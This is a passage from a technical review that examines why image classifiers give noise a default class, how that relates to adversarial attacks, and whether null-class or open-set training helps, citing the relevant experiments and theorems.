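| ResNet-50 | window screen, 78.8% | window screen, 39.1% (weaker filter); swing, 20.1% (stronger filter) |

None of the attack labels for VGG16 and DenseNet-121 appears among the labels that Menn and colleagues counted for 1,000 noise images, so each attack label probably accounts for less than 0.3% of noise images in the networks they tested. The attack and noise labels are similar in that socks, curtains and prayer rugs are all textiles, but predicting textiles for both kinds of input is a much weaker overlap than predicting the same class.

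Of the eight attack results, only "window screen" exactly matches a label given to noise. This match is less impressive than it first looks, because there were eight results to compare and some of the 1,000 classes were likelier than others. Noise is also as fine-grained as the texture that the filter adds, so one feature may account for both labels.

The match also holds only for the weaker filter, although a larger change should make the model predict a fallback class more often. "Swing", the most common class under the stronger filter, is not among ResNet50's noise labels.

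These comparisons may not involve the same networks. Menn and colleagues took their models from the PyTorchCV collection, Ye and colleagues took theirs from Torchvision, and Warnecke and Rieck say only that theirs were public. The weights may differ, and so could the default class. This weakens the evidence from the mismatches for VGG16 and DenseNet-121 as much as the evidence from the match for ResNet-50. Running a thousand noise images through the networks that Ye and colleagues or Warnecke and Rieck attacked would remove this doubt.

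### A frog that may have been an iguana

Another apparent match comes from CIFAR-10. Ye and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of a VGG19 trained on ImageNet and trained new final layers to classify CIFAR-10 images, reaching 87% accuracy. When they added the pattern they had computed for the ImageNet version to the CIFAR-10 images, the new network labelled 99.99% of them "frog".

"Frog" was also the most common label for noise in the networks of Nayak and colleagues and of Goodfellow and colleagues. This is about the closest the CIFAR-10 literature comes to the predicted result. But the three networks are different, and Ye and colleagues didn't test theirs on noise, so its default class is unknown. Because CIFAR-10 networks label noise mostly as "frog", "cat" or "bird", the probability of a coincidental match is also higher than one in ten.

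Another explanation is that the new final layers may have matched iguana-like features in the pattern to the most similar class available. The original ImageNet network labelled the same pattern "common iguana" with 100% confidence, and since the convolutional layers had not changed, they would still have detected whatever iguana-like features it contained. CIFAR-10 has no reptiles, and of its ten classes the frog is arguably the most like an iguana.

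## Why a network has a default prediction

Noise images of one kind all produce nearly the same averaged features, so the default class comes down to one short calculation. Let $\bar f$ be the typical list of features that a network computes for noise just before its last layer. The last layer then gives class $k$ the logit

$$z_k = w_k \cdot \bar f + b_k$$

where $w_k$ is the class's list of weights and $b_k$ is its bias, a constant that the network adds whatever the image. The class with the highest total is the default. This accounts for the near-unanimous counts, but it leaves open why the total is highest for "bird" in one CIFAR-10 network, "cat" in another and "frog" in a third. The proposed causes differ over which term decides the matter, and over whether the photographs, the training process or the random starting weights are responsible.

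### The largest bias in the last layer

Dai first guessed that noise might contain nothing for the network to detect. If every feature is close to zero, so is $w_k \cdot \bar f$, and the network predicts the class with the largest bias. This did not explain why the CIFAR-10 network Dai checked labelled noise "bird", because "bird" did not have the largest bias and the weighted-feature term was not small.

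Dai gives no values for either term, and the check covers one network. Still, noise probably doesn't leave the features empty in most convolutional networks, because it is likely to trigger many of them weakly somewhere in the image. These networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so an averaged feature is zero only if it is absent everywhere in the image. For any other network, a researcher could set all the last-layer biases to the same value and repeat the noise test. If the label stays the same, those biases were not the cause.

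### Varied photographs and simple textures

Menn and colleagues suggest that cats and birds in CIFAR-10 vary so much in shape and posture that it is hard for a network to learn specific features for them. The network may therefore learn to assign anything hard to distinguish to one of those two classes. Dai considered a geometric version of this idea, in which the bird photographs are spread so widely that the region around them also includes random images. Dai tested it by grouping the images with K-means, which forms clusters of nearby points, and matching the clusters to the classes, but found nothing distinctive about the birds.

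This negative result is weak because Dai clustered the original images, and two photographs can be far apart in pixel values but close together in the features that a network computes, or the reverse. The variety explanation also has other problems. Bird photographs, however varied, occupy practically none of the space of possible images, so their variety alone doesn't explain why a network would classify random noise as a bird. And if the variety of the photographs determined the default class, networks trained on the same photographs should share one. The explanation could still hold if cats, birds and frogs were about equally varied and small differences between networks determined which of them became the default, but nobody seems to have ranked the ten classes by variety.

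For ImageNet, Menn and colleagues propose a different cause. The default classes of their four networks, including chain mail and doormat, all contain simple shapes such as grids and squares. They suggest that a network treats these as "base classes", which it predicts unless an image provides further information.

The resemblance is more plausible than the starting point. Like close-up photographs of woven or meshed things, noise is fine-grained and has no large shapes. Several of the rarer noise labels also fit, since "jean" and "dishrag" are fabrics, and tennis balls, golf balls and armadillos have finely patterned surfaces. "Nematode" and "goose" fit badly. The strength of the pattern is hard to judge without knowing how many of the 1,000 classes have a fine texture.

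CIFAR-10 has no textiles, but fur, feathers and foliage are more like static than a car door or an empty sky is, which might explain why its known default classes are all animals. Dai raised the related possibility that bird photographs have backgrounds resembling random noise, but did not test it. If that were right, networks would classify noise as "bird" because of the backgrounds rather than the birds themselves.

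If the texture explanation is right, smoothing the noise should change its label, and a plain grey image should not be classified as a doormat. The variety explanation does not predict this.

### The optimal constant solution

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) propose that a network's predictions drift towards a default, the optimal constant solution, as inputs become less familiar. This is the output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to give the same output for every image.

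For cross-entropy the solution is easy to derive. Let $\pi_j$ be the fraction of training images in class $j$. With constant logits $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the average loss is

$$L = -\sum_j \pi_j \log p_j = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - \sum_j \pi_j z_j$$

and its derivative with respect to the logit of class $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \pi_i$$

The loss is lowest where every derivative is zero, so $p_i = \pi_i$. The best constant prediction is therefore the list of class frequencies. A network that output these frequencies for every input would always predict the most common class.

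CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of each class, so the optimal constant solution assigns a probability of 10% to each of the ten classes. All the logits are then equal, and no class wins. A real network will only come close to this solution, so a tiny imbalance decides the label. If one logit is 0.05 higher than the other nine, its class gets a probability of about 10.5% and the rest get just under 10%. Every noise image would receive that label as long as the logits varied by less than 0.05 from image to image. The constant solution is therefore compatible with every noise image getting the same label on CIFAR-10, but it can't explain why that label is "bird".

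Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested each on data that differed from its training set.

| Training data | What changed in the test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial corruptions of increasing strength |
| ImageNet (200 classes) | Sketches and artistic renditions |
| OfficeHome (product images) | Photographs, clip art and art |
| Living-17 (living things) | New subclasses of the same classes |
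| Non-living-26 (objects) | New subclasses of the same classes |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |
| Skin-lesion images | Patients from other countries |
| UTKFace (faces labelled by age) | Blur |

To measure how unfamiliar the test data were, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the test data from the training data. The score is the classifier's average confidence that the test data are test data, which is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. They then measured how far the original network's predictions were from the constant solution. When the original network was itself a classifier, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they differ. As the test data became less familiar, the predictions moved closer to the constant solution on all eight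 datasets.

For a classifier with $m$ equally common classes, this divergence equals $\log m$ minus the entropy of the prediction. Moving towards the constant solution is then the same as becoming less certain, so the divergence can't distinguish it from an ordinary loss of confidence. Kang and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to predict a number and its uncertainty, which allows a better test. For these networks, the constant solution is the average value with high uncertainty. If unfamiliar inputs merely made all the outputs smaller, the predicted uncertainty should have shrunk, but it grew.

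The Amazon result is less convincing because Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews that the network misclassified. They did this to make the shift larger, but a network is probably less confident about misclassified reviews anyway.

### Why the signal might fade

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to signal lost inside the network. Each layer multiplies its incoming features by a matrix of weights and adds biases. In a trained network, the features of familiar images lie mostly along the few directions that the matrix amplifies. More of an unfamiliar image's features lie along other directions, so less of the signal gets through. This loss accumulates from layer to layer until the biases determine most of the output.

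They checked this by rotating MNIST digits and adding noise to CIFAR-10 photographs. In the later layers, the weighted features shrank as the rotation or noise increased. They also calculated what the network would output if the signal at a late layer were zero, leaving only the constants from there onwards, and the result was close to the constant solution. The same pattern appeared in an ImageNet network and in networks with different kinds of normalisation layers, which rescale features during training.

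Dai's check doesn't rule this out, because it covered only the last layer's biases, and the constants here can build up over several layers. Dai also observed that the weighted-feature term for noise wasn't small, which fits less well, though the term could still have been smaller than for photographs.

Kang and colleagues also prove a theorem about a much simpler network, which has two classes, ReLU functions and no biases. Training minimises an exponential loss by gradient descent with infinitely small steps until the network separates all the training examples by a clear margin. If such a network is deep and wide, each weight matrix passes on little besides a single direction. An input whose representation has little of that direction in even one layer should then produce a small output.

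The theorem neither proves nor disproves the hypothesis that unfamiliar inputs lack that direction. The published bound is also loose. One of its terms approaches a constant as the network gets deeper, so the bound doesn't imply that the output approaches zero, although a tighter expression in the proof does shrink with depth.

A second result may better explain a default class. If the network has one bias in its last layer, that bias is proportional to the sum of the labels, $+1$ or $-1$, over the training examples that the network separates least clearly. The bias matches the constant solution if these difficult examples have the same mix of classes as the whole dataset, but they may not. If 60 of 100 difficult examples were cats and 40 were dogs, the bias would favour "cat" even if the training set had equal numbers of each. A balanced dataset could therefore produce a definite default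 class, though Kang and colleagues don't test this.

### Where the drift reverses

Attacks have the opposite effect. Kang and colleagues found that when they applied FGSM to an MNIST classifier, its predictions were further from the constant solution than for ordinary test digits, and its features were larger throughout the network. They suggest that the attack aligns the features with the weights, which unfamiliar inputs normally don't do.

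This is strong evidence against the constant solution as an explanation for why attacks and noise might end in the same class. On this account, noise gets its label because little signal reaches the last layer, but an attacked image gets its label because a strong signal does.

Noise doesn't always weaken the signal. In the network that estimates age from faces, blur moved the predictions towards the constant solution, but impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, moved them away from it and enlarged the features. The network also predicted higher ages for noisier faces. Kang and colleagues think it may have learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. This is the same texture explanation given for "doormat", but the evidence is better than a list of class names because the predicted age rose with the amount of noise.

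### Using the constant solution to abstain

If the drift is reliable, a designer can choose a loss whose constant solution is a cautious action. Kang and colleagues tried this with a network that can abstain. A correct label earns a reward of 1, a wrong label earns −4, and abstaining earns 0, so guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the guess has more than an 80% chance of being right.

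They trained the network to predict the reward of each action. On CIFAR-10, always choosing the same class would earn an average of

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$$

so the constant solution is $-3.5$ for each of the ten classes and 0 for abstaining. As they added noise to photographs of automobiles, the predicted rewards approached these values and the network abstained more often. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining is never the correct label in its training data. The reward-predicting network did increasingly better than the classifier as the inputs became less familiar, on CIFAR-10 and three of the other datasets. Kang and colleagues expect that specialised methods would do better still.

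### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves almost the reverse of what Kang and colleagues observed. The theorem covers networks built from ordinary fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU functions. Multiplying almost any input $x$ by a large enough number $\alpha$ makes such a network give some class a probability as close to 1 as one likes.

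1. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. The points $\alpha x$ form a ray. Because the regions are convex, a ray that leaves one can never return to it. With finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
3. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha \, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed.
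4. Let $k^*$ be the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$. Its probability is

$$p_{k^*} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{\alpha (v_l - v_{k^*}) \cdot x \, + \, a_l - a_{k^*}}}$$

Every $(v_l - v_{k^*}) \cdot x$ is negative, so each term of the sum shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows, and the probability approaches 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical $v_k$ in the same region, a condition that a trained network almost certainly meets. As with attacks along a fixed direction, the class with the steepest slope wins. The theorem predicts high confidence in that class, but different rays can have different winners, so the theorem alone doesn't predict a default class.

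Some kinds of classifier avoid high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training examples, assign nearly equal probability to every class when an input is far from those examples.

Pixel values can't exceed 1, which limits how far the theorem applies to images. The brightest of the 3,072 values in a uniform noise image is typically about 0.9997, so the image can be scaled up by only 0.03% before it leaves the permitted range. Hein and colleagues found that their networks needed uniform noise to be scaled by a median factor of 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of house numbers, to reach 99.9% confidence.

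They then clipped the scaled images back into the permitted range, and more than 98% of them still received a confidence above 95%. The experiment shows that networks can be extremely confident about meaningless images with valid pixels. However, the clipped images are no longer uniform noise. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values end up at full brightness, so the image is mostly white with scattered darker values.

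### Ten per cent or a hundred?

On CIFAR-10, confidence on noise would be 10% if the network had reached the constant solution, and nearly 100% if the noise lay far enough along a ray. Hein and colleagues measured the average confidence of ordinary networks on noise they had smoothed and then stretched to full contrast. They also ran PGD from these noise images with a perturbation budget of 0.3, searching for the highest confidence in any class.

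| Training data | Test images | Smoothed noise | Smoothed noise after PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100% |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, so its constant solution gives each class 1%.

All four networks were less confident about the noise than about real test images, as Kang and colleagues would expect. Even so, 82.5% is much closer to the confidence for photographs than to 10%. This may be partly because smoothing leaves soft blobs that a network could mistake for parts of objects. But Goodfellow and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was also highly confident about most unsmoothed noise images, so the evidence suggests that predictions move towards the constant solution without reaching it.

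PGD raised the confidence to 100% in every case. It had the same effect on ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs with a budget of 0.1. FGSM also drove the predictions on MNIST away from the constant solution.

### Preferences before training

A network can have a default class before it is trained. *Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2023) tested small convolutional networks with random weights on the cat and dog images in CIFAR-10. Networks of one design usually labelled about half the images "dog". Networks with ReLU functions and max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, usually labelled either almost all of them "dog" or almost none.

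The cause is that ReLU outputs can't be negative, so their averages over the data are above zero. The next layer multiplies these averages by random weights, which gives each class its own constant offset. Functions with outputs balanced around zero, such as the hyperbolic tangent, don't create the offset if the inputs are centred on zero too. Francazi and colleagues measure the strength of the effect as

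$$\gamma = \frac{\text{variance of the offsets between random sets of weights}}{\text{variance of an output between images}}$$

In a two-class network with $\gamma = 4$, an offset gap of typical size puts about 98% of the images in one class. How a trained network divides noise inputs among its classes depends on a similar comparison.

Larger pooling areas and inputs with a non-zero average strengthen the bias and can also create it. Extra layers strengthen it but can't create it. The theory assumes Gaussian noise as input, but the effect was stronger with real images, whose pixels are correlated.

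In *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025), Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues find that the favoured class depends on the network's random starting weights. They also show that placing the normalisation layers after the ReLU functions keeps the initial predictions balanced, whereas placing them before, as is usual in ResNets, leaves some of the bias.

### Does the initial preference survive?

On ordinary photographs, the preference has to disappear if the network is to become accurate. If a network predicts one class for a fraction $G$ of a balanced test set with $m$ classes, at least $G - 1/m$ of its predictions are wrong, so

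$$\text{accuracy} \leq 1 - \left(G - \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

Each class makes up 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set, so a network with 95% accuracy can assign at most 15% of the test images to any one class. This limit doesn't apply to noise. Training could remove a preference for one class on photographs but leave it intact on inputs that never affect the loss.

*Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025) describes how this preference changed as a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. At the start, the network gave one class a probability close to 1 for almost every image. With cross-entropy, the average probability of the correct label converged to about 10% for every class during the first pass through the data, and the network learned to tell the classes apart only later.

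With ten equally common classes, the optimal constant solution is to give each a probability of ten per cent. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) argue that networks generally go through an early phase of predicting this kind of constant. A bias acts like an input that has the same value for every example. All the examples push it in a consistent direction, so the network learns the average label before it learns the differences between examples. Rubruck and colleagues proved this for linear networks and observed the same phase in convolutional networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The phase also appeared without biases when the inputs were correlated. This may be why the constants that Kang and colleagues measured match the class frequencies.

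The choice of loss can prevent the correction. Pellegrino and colleagues also trained with a loss meant to protect against mislabelled data, which ignores any image if the network gives its correct label a probability of 10% or less. With this loss, the class favoured at the start stayed dominant for all 20 passes through the data, and the network learned little about the others.

The evidence for a lasting effect under standard training is weak. When Francazi and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the largest class's share of the predictions fell as accuracy rose. Networks that began with less bias still did better on test images after the training curves met. But their normalisation layers were also in a different place, which alone could explain the difference.

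The clearest sign that an initial bias can survive training comes from language models. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random sequences of tokens, the word fragments that such models process, to untrained models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, one set of starting weights made token 23,062 the most common prediction at every sequence length. Another set favoured token 20,694, which the model predicted for up to 10.2% of the sequences. After training, enough of the initial pattern remained for Li and colleagues to tell apart models that differed only in their starting weights. But a detectable trace is much weaker than a default class, and these models don't classify images.

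The known default classes of CIFAR-10 networks suggest that chance at most partly determines which class becomes the default. Dai tested at least three networks, Menn and colleagues four, and Nayak and colleagues one. All eight defaults are "bird", "cat" or "frog". If each network had drawn its default at random from the ten classes, the probability that all eight would fall within the same three classes, whichever those were, would be below 1%. Dai's default also stayed the same after retraining from new random weights. The photographs may narrow the choice to a few classes, while the architecture or the starting weights determine which of these becomes the default.

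### An experiment to separate the causes

None of these studies appears to have tracked an image classifier's noise label from its random starting weights to the end of training. To test whether the initial preference survives, a researcher could train 30 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and different starting weights, and record each network's most common noise label before and after training. If the preference doesn't survive, about three of the 30 networks should have the same label both times by chance, and nine or more would in only about one in 500 such experiments.

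Testing the other explanations requires changing the network, the noise or the training data, then comparing the results with those from the original networks. Suppose the original networks usually default to "bird".

| Proposed cause | Change | Result if the cause is right |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer bias | Make the last-layer biases equal | Noise is no longer "bird" |
| Variety | Train on 5,000 altered copies of 100 bird photographs | Noise is no longer "bird" |
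| Texture | Put static behind the trucks in the training photographs | Noise becomes "truck" |
| Optimal constant solution | Make 40% of the training photographs trucks | Noise becomes "truck", with a confidence near 40% |
| Linear growth along a ray | Scale the noise beyond the pixel range | Confidence approaches 100% |

More than one of these could succeed, because the causes can act together. A larger share of trucks in the training data might raise the truck bias and also teach the network more truck textures. To separate these effects, a researcher can record $w_k \cdot \bar f$ and $b_k$ for every class and repeat the noise test with the features of a late layer set to zero. If the label stays the same without image signal, the network's constants are enough to produce it. If the label changes, the noise must contain something the network associates with the default class, and smoothing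 the noise step by step would show whether it is fine texture.

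## Training a network with an explicit class for unfamiliar inputs

If a network responds to strongly attacked images as it does to noise, training it to label noise "none of these" should also change how it labels attacked images. Researchers can test this by adding a "none of these" class, called a null class, and training it on images that haven't been attacked. Networks that learned the null class from plain noise alone still misclassified most attacked images.

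A failure in this test shows that the network can separate noise from attacked images, but not that the two never shared a label. Noise is easy to distinguish from photographs, so a network could learn to recognise it and leave its other boundaries as they were. The network might have labelled both kinds of input "frog" before the training and moved only the noise to the null class afterwards.

The null images also can't be attacked images. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an extra class trained on attacked images, which may be a useful defence but can't be used to test the link between attacks and noise.

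### A classifier with three pixels

Roos first tried a null class on three-pixel images, because every possible image is then a point in a cube. Each training image contained a "down ramp" (brightness 2/3, then 1/3) or an "up ramp" (1/3, then 2/3) in two neighbouring pixels, with small random variations. Ordinary training divided the whole cube between the two classes, and parts of the "up" region were close to real down ramps.

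Roos then replaced half of the training images with uniform noise labelled as null. The two ramp regions shrank to fit tightly around the genuine ramps, and the rest of the cube became null. This meant an attacker could hardly turn a down ramp into an "up" prediction without drawing an actual up ramp.

Noise works here because it covers every part of the cube. Training used roughly 15,000 noise images, about one for every small cube with sides of 0.04. An MNIST image, however, has 784 pixels. Even splitting each pixel's range into a dark half and a light half gives $2^{784}$ regions, about $10^{236}$, and noise images can cover almost none of them.

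### Three kinds of null image

For MNIST, Roos used a convolutional network with 11 outputs, one for each digit and one for the null class. He made three kinds of null image:

- **Uniform noise:** independent random pixels.
- **Mixed digits:** the average of two images of different digits.
- **Shuffled digits:** a digit cut into square tiles, between 1 and 14 pixels wide, and rearranged at random.

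He trained networks on all seven combinations of these, with null images making up half the training data, and a baseline without null images. He repeated the whole set 30 times. All eight versions classified about 99% of ordinary test digits correctly.

The baseline also had the eleventh output, but its training data included no examples for it. It never predicted "null", even for null images, so a spare output doesn't automatically become a fallback. Training lowers the "null" score on every digit, and the score evidently stays low on unfamiliar images too. The result may depend on the training method, because *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) notes that placeholder outputs for unknown classes can help networks recognise unfamiliar inputs.

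Roos then ran FGSM against the baseline and tested the other networks on the attacked images. For most digits, the smallest budget that changed the baseline's prediction was below 0.4. He also varied the budget from 0 to 1. In the table, a "null" prediction counts as a success because it is not a wrong digit.

| Null images used in training | Result on attacked digits |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise only | Slightly fewer wrong digits than the baseline |
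| Mixed digits included | Few wrong digits up to a budget of about 0.6 |
| Shuffled digits included | Few wrong digits from a budget of about 0.5 upwards |
| Mixed and shuffled digits | Almost no wrong digits at any budget |

The best networks were also overcautious. They gave a null label to nearly all images attacked with a budget above 0.1, including many digits that a person could easily read.

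The geometry of MNIST explains much of this. Nearly all of a digit's pixels are black or white, so each digit lies near a corner of the space of possible images. A uniform noise image is typically at an L2 distance of $\sqrt{784/3} \approx 16$ from any such corner. An attack with a budget of 0.3 per pixel can move a digit by at most $0.3\sqrt{784} = 8.4$, so it can't reach the region where noise lies. Mixed digits lie between the corners, and FGSM moves an image into that region when it pushes the image from one digit towards another.

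At a budget of 1, FGSM turns nearly every pixel it acts on fully black or fully white. The resulting image has much higher contrast than uniform noise and looks more like a shuffled digit, especially one cut into single-pixel tiles. Noise-only training may therefore have failed at large budgets partly because uniform noise differs too much from these images. Training on random black-and-white pixels would test this, but Roos did not try that or test single-pixel tiles separately.

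Roos tested only FGSM attacks on MNIST, using images made against the baseline. An attacker who targets a null-trained network directly might do much better.

### Blended images on CIFAR-10

Two years earlier, Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues had trained a network with a similar class, which they called a "dustbin" (*Towards Dependable Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs) with Out-distribution Learning*, 2018). For MNIST, they trained this class on printed letters, and for CIFAR-10, on photographs of unrelated objects from CIFAR-100. They also added blends of similar-looking images from different classes. The table gives the share of attacked images that were assigned to a wrong class other than the dustbin, averaged over five attacks.

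| Dustbin training images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 55.6% |
| Unrelated images | 42.2% | 31.9% |
| Unrelated images and blends | 4.0% | 24.9% |

The network trained on letters put 99.96% of new letters in the dustbin, but only 4.7% of the images from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label. A network can therefore reject nearly all of one kind of unfamiliar image and still accept nearly all of another. Adding blends to the training data raised the share of DeepFool images in the dustbin to 89.8%.

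Blends helped much less on CIFAR-10, and the full dustbin training lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 90.5% to 86.7%. Photographs contain many intermediate pixel values, so they don't sit at corners with blends between them, as digits do. These attacks, like Roos's, came from separate networks.

### One gradient step away from noise

Goodfellow and colleagues counted any prediction above 50% on Gaussian noise as an error, and an ordinary MNIST maxout network made this error on 98.35% of noise images. They could train a maxout network to make no such errors without making it worse at classifying ordinary images. But moving a noise image by a single gradient step could still fool the trained network, which had learned to handle only typical noise.

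Two other networks were trained on digits with different kinds of random noise added and the correct labels kept. With a budget of 0.25, FGSM caused errors on 86.2% and 90.4% of images for these networks, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary maxout network. Training on FGSM images reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

Hein and colleagues tested the connection between noise and attacks more fully, by changing the loss instead of adding a null class. Half of each training batch was smoothed noise, and the loss on this half was lowest when the network gave every class the same probability. In a second version, they used PGD to find the image near each noise image on which the network was most confident, and trained on that image instead. The table shows the average confidence of their CIFAR-10 networks, where 10% is the lowest possible value.

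| Test images | Ordinary training | Plain noise added | Worst-case noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Smoothed noise after PGD | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Photographs after PGD | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Plain noise training reduced the confidence on noise to its minimum but had no effect on attacked photographs. This is stronger evidence than Roos's result because it comes from photographs and a stronger attack, PGD.

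Worst-case noise training did lower the confidence on attacked photographs, so the two problems are not entirely separate. But confidence was still not useful for detecting attacks, because a randomly chosen attacked photograph had lower confidence than an ordinary one only about 51% of the time, and chance would give 50%.

### A noise category can be nearly free

In *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces*, Fan and Yezzi (2018) added a random-noise category to a small CIFAR-10 classifier to see whether it would improve accuracy on ordinary photographs. They trained on subsets of the photographs, with five noise images for every photograph, and averaged each result over 50 runs.

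The gains were small and tended to shrink as the training set grew. Averaged over four subsets of each size, accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points with a quarter of the training photographs, 1.5 with half and 0.9 with three quarters. The networks labelled at most about 5 of the 10,000 test photographs as noise. Fan and Yezzi suggest that noise images push the boundaries closer to the centre of each real class.

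These small gains and rare confusions are consistent with noise lying far from photographs. A network can learn to recognise noise without much changing the boundaries that attacks normally cross, such as the one between cats and dogs. But Fan and Yezzi did not attack the networks that had a noise category, so their results support this only indirectly.

Some kinds of extra image helped, but accuracy fell when they trained with images of solid colours or with a mixture of Gaussian noise of different brightness and contrast. They think the noise mixture failed because networks tend to join each class into one connected region, which is difficult if the examples form separate clusters. A null class for static, blank frames and unfamiliar objects would have the same problem.

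### Small features instead of an extra class

*Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) makes a similar objection to a null class, which it calls a background class. Such a class requires the network to put the features of all unknown inputs in one region, even if some of them resemble a real class. The paper instead proposes two losses that use unknown training images but need no extra output.

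The first, the Entropic Open-Set loss, is the usual cross-entropy for images of known classes. For an unknown image and $m$ known classes, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p_j$$

which is lowest when every $p_j$ equals $1/m$. The second, the Objectosphere loss, also controls the length of the feature list $f$ that enters the last layer. It adds $\lambda\lVert f\rVert^2$ for an unknown image and $\lambda\max(\xi-\lVert f\rVert,0)^2$ for a known one. Unknown images are thus pushed towards zero features and known ones towards a length of at least $\xi$, while $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

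If the last layer has no biases, zero features give every class a logit of zero, so no class is the default. In practice the features are small but not exactly zero, so one class still has a slightly higher logit than the others, but a confidence threshold can reject that prediction.

To compare the methods, Dhamija and colleagues set the threshold so that only 1% of unknown test images passed as a known class. They then measured how many known images passed the threshold with the correct label.

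| Known classes | Unknown images in training | Unknown images in testing | Ordinary training | Background class | Entropic Open-Set | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | Devanagari characters | 7.8% | 75.3% | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Half of CIFAR-100 | Other half of CIFAR-100 | 23.4% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Half of CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 46.0% | 48.0% | 42.8% | 50.7% |

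The background class improved results a lot on handwritten characters, moderately on CIFAR-100 photographs and very little on house numbers. The new losses did much better than a background class on characters, but the differences on CIFAR-100 were small. On house numbers, the Entropic Open-Set loss did worse than ordinary training.

The choice of training images also mattered. An MNIST network that had learned to reject handwritten letters also rejected CIFAR photographs, but learning to reject the photographs gave no protection against letters. Dhamija and colleagues explain that letters share many attributes with digits, while photographs are easy to tell apart from digits. To reject letters, the network has to learn a boundary close to the digits. Noise is even easier to tell apart from digits than photographs are, which may be why training on it protects so little.

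Two other studies fit this account. *Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (2018) argues that dustbin images should surround all the real classes, because a compact set near one class leaves much of the space uncovered. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) tested CIFAR-10 networks with background classes. Background images from a varied photograph collection helped the networks reject unmodified images from other collections too. The study reports that a background class clearly helped against attacks that started from unfamiliar images when its training images came from the same collection as those starting images.

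### Recent attacks on unfamiliar inputs

Newer networks still have this problem. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) started from a black image and searched for small changes that would make an ImageNet network confidently predict a chosen class. They tested AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The search changed less than 4% of the pixels on average and succeeded for 89% to 100% of the 1,000 classes, depending on the network. The images remained meaningless to people. A nearly black image can therefore receive almost any label, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network puts everything unrecognisable in one default class.

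Gupta and colleagues then added a 1,001st class for fooling images and retrained each network's last layer with it. They also repeated the search from Nguyen and colleagues that evolves each pixel independently.

| Network | SPOOF, before | SPOOF, after | Evolved pixels, before | Evolved pixels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 89.1% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.0% | 94.2% | 96.4% | 35.4% |
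| ViT-B/16 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are the share of target classes for which the attack succeeded. SPOOF had three times as many attempts after the retraining, so the small rise for AlexNet doesn't mean that the extra class made it more vulnerable. The extra class protected ResNet-50 from evolved pixels, but not from SPOOF. Retraining only the last layer left the features unchanged, so retraining the whole network might work better.

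In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) studied the opposite kind of attack, which changes a photograph beyond recognition while keeping the network's predicted label the same. In a pilot study, five people recognised only 8% of the most heavily altered CIFAR-10 images and usually answered "cannot tell". The network labelled all of these images correctly, with close to 100% confidence. An image can therefore look like coloured static to a person without ending in the network's default class. Because the attack was designed to preserve the label, this result does not show which class an ordinary strong attack would end in.

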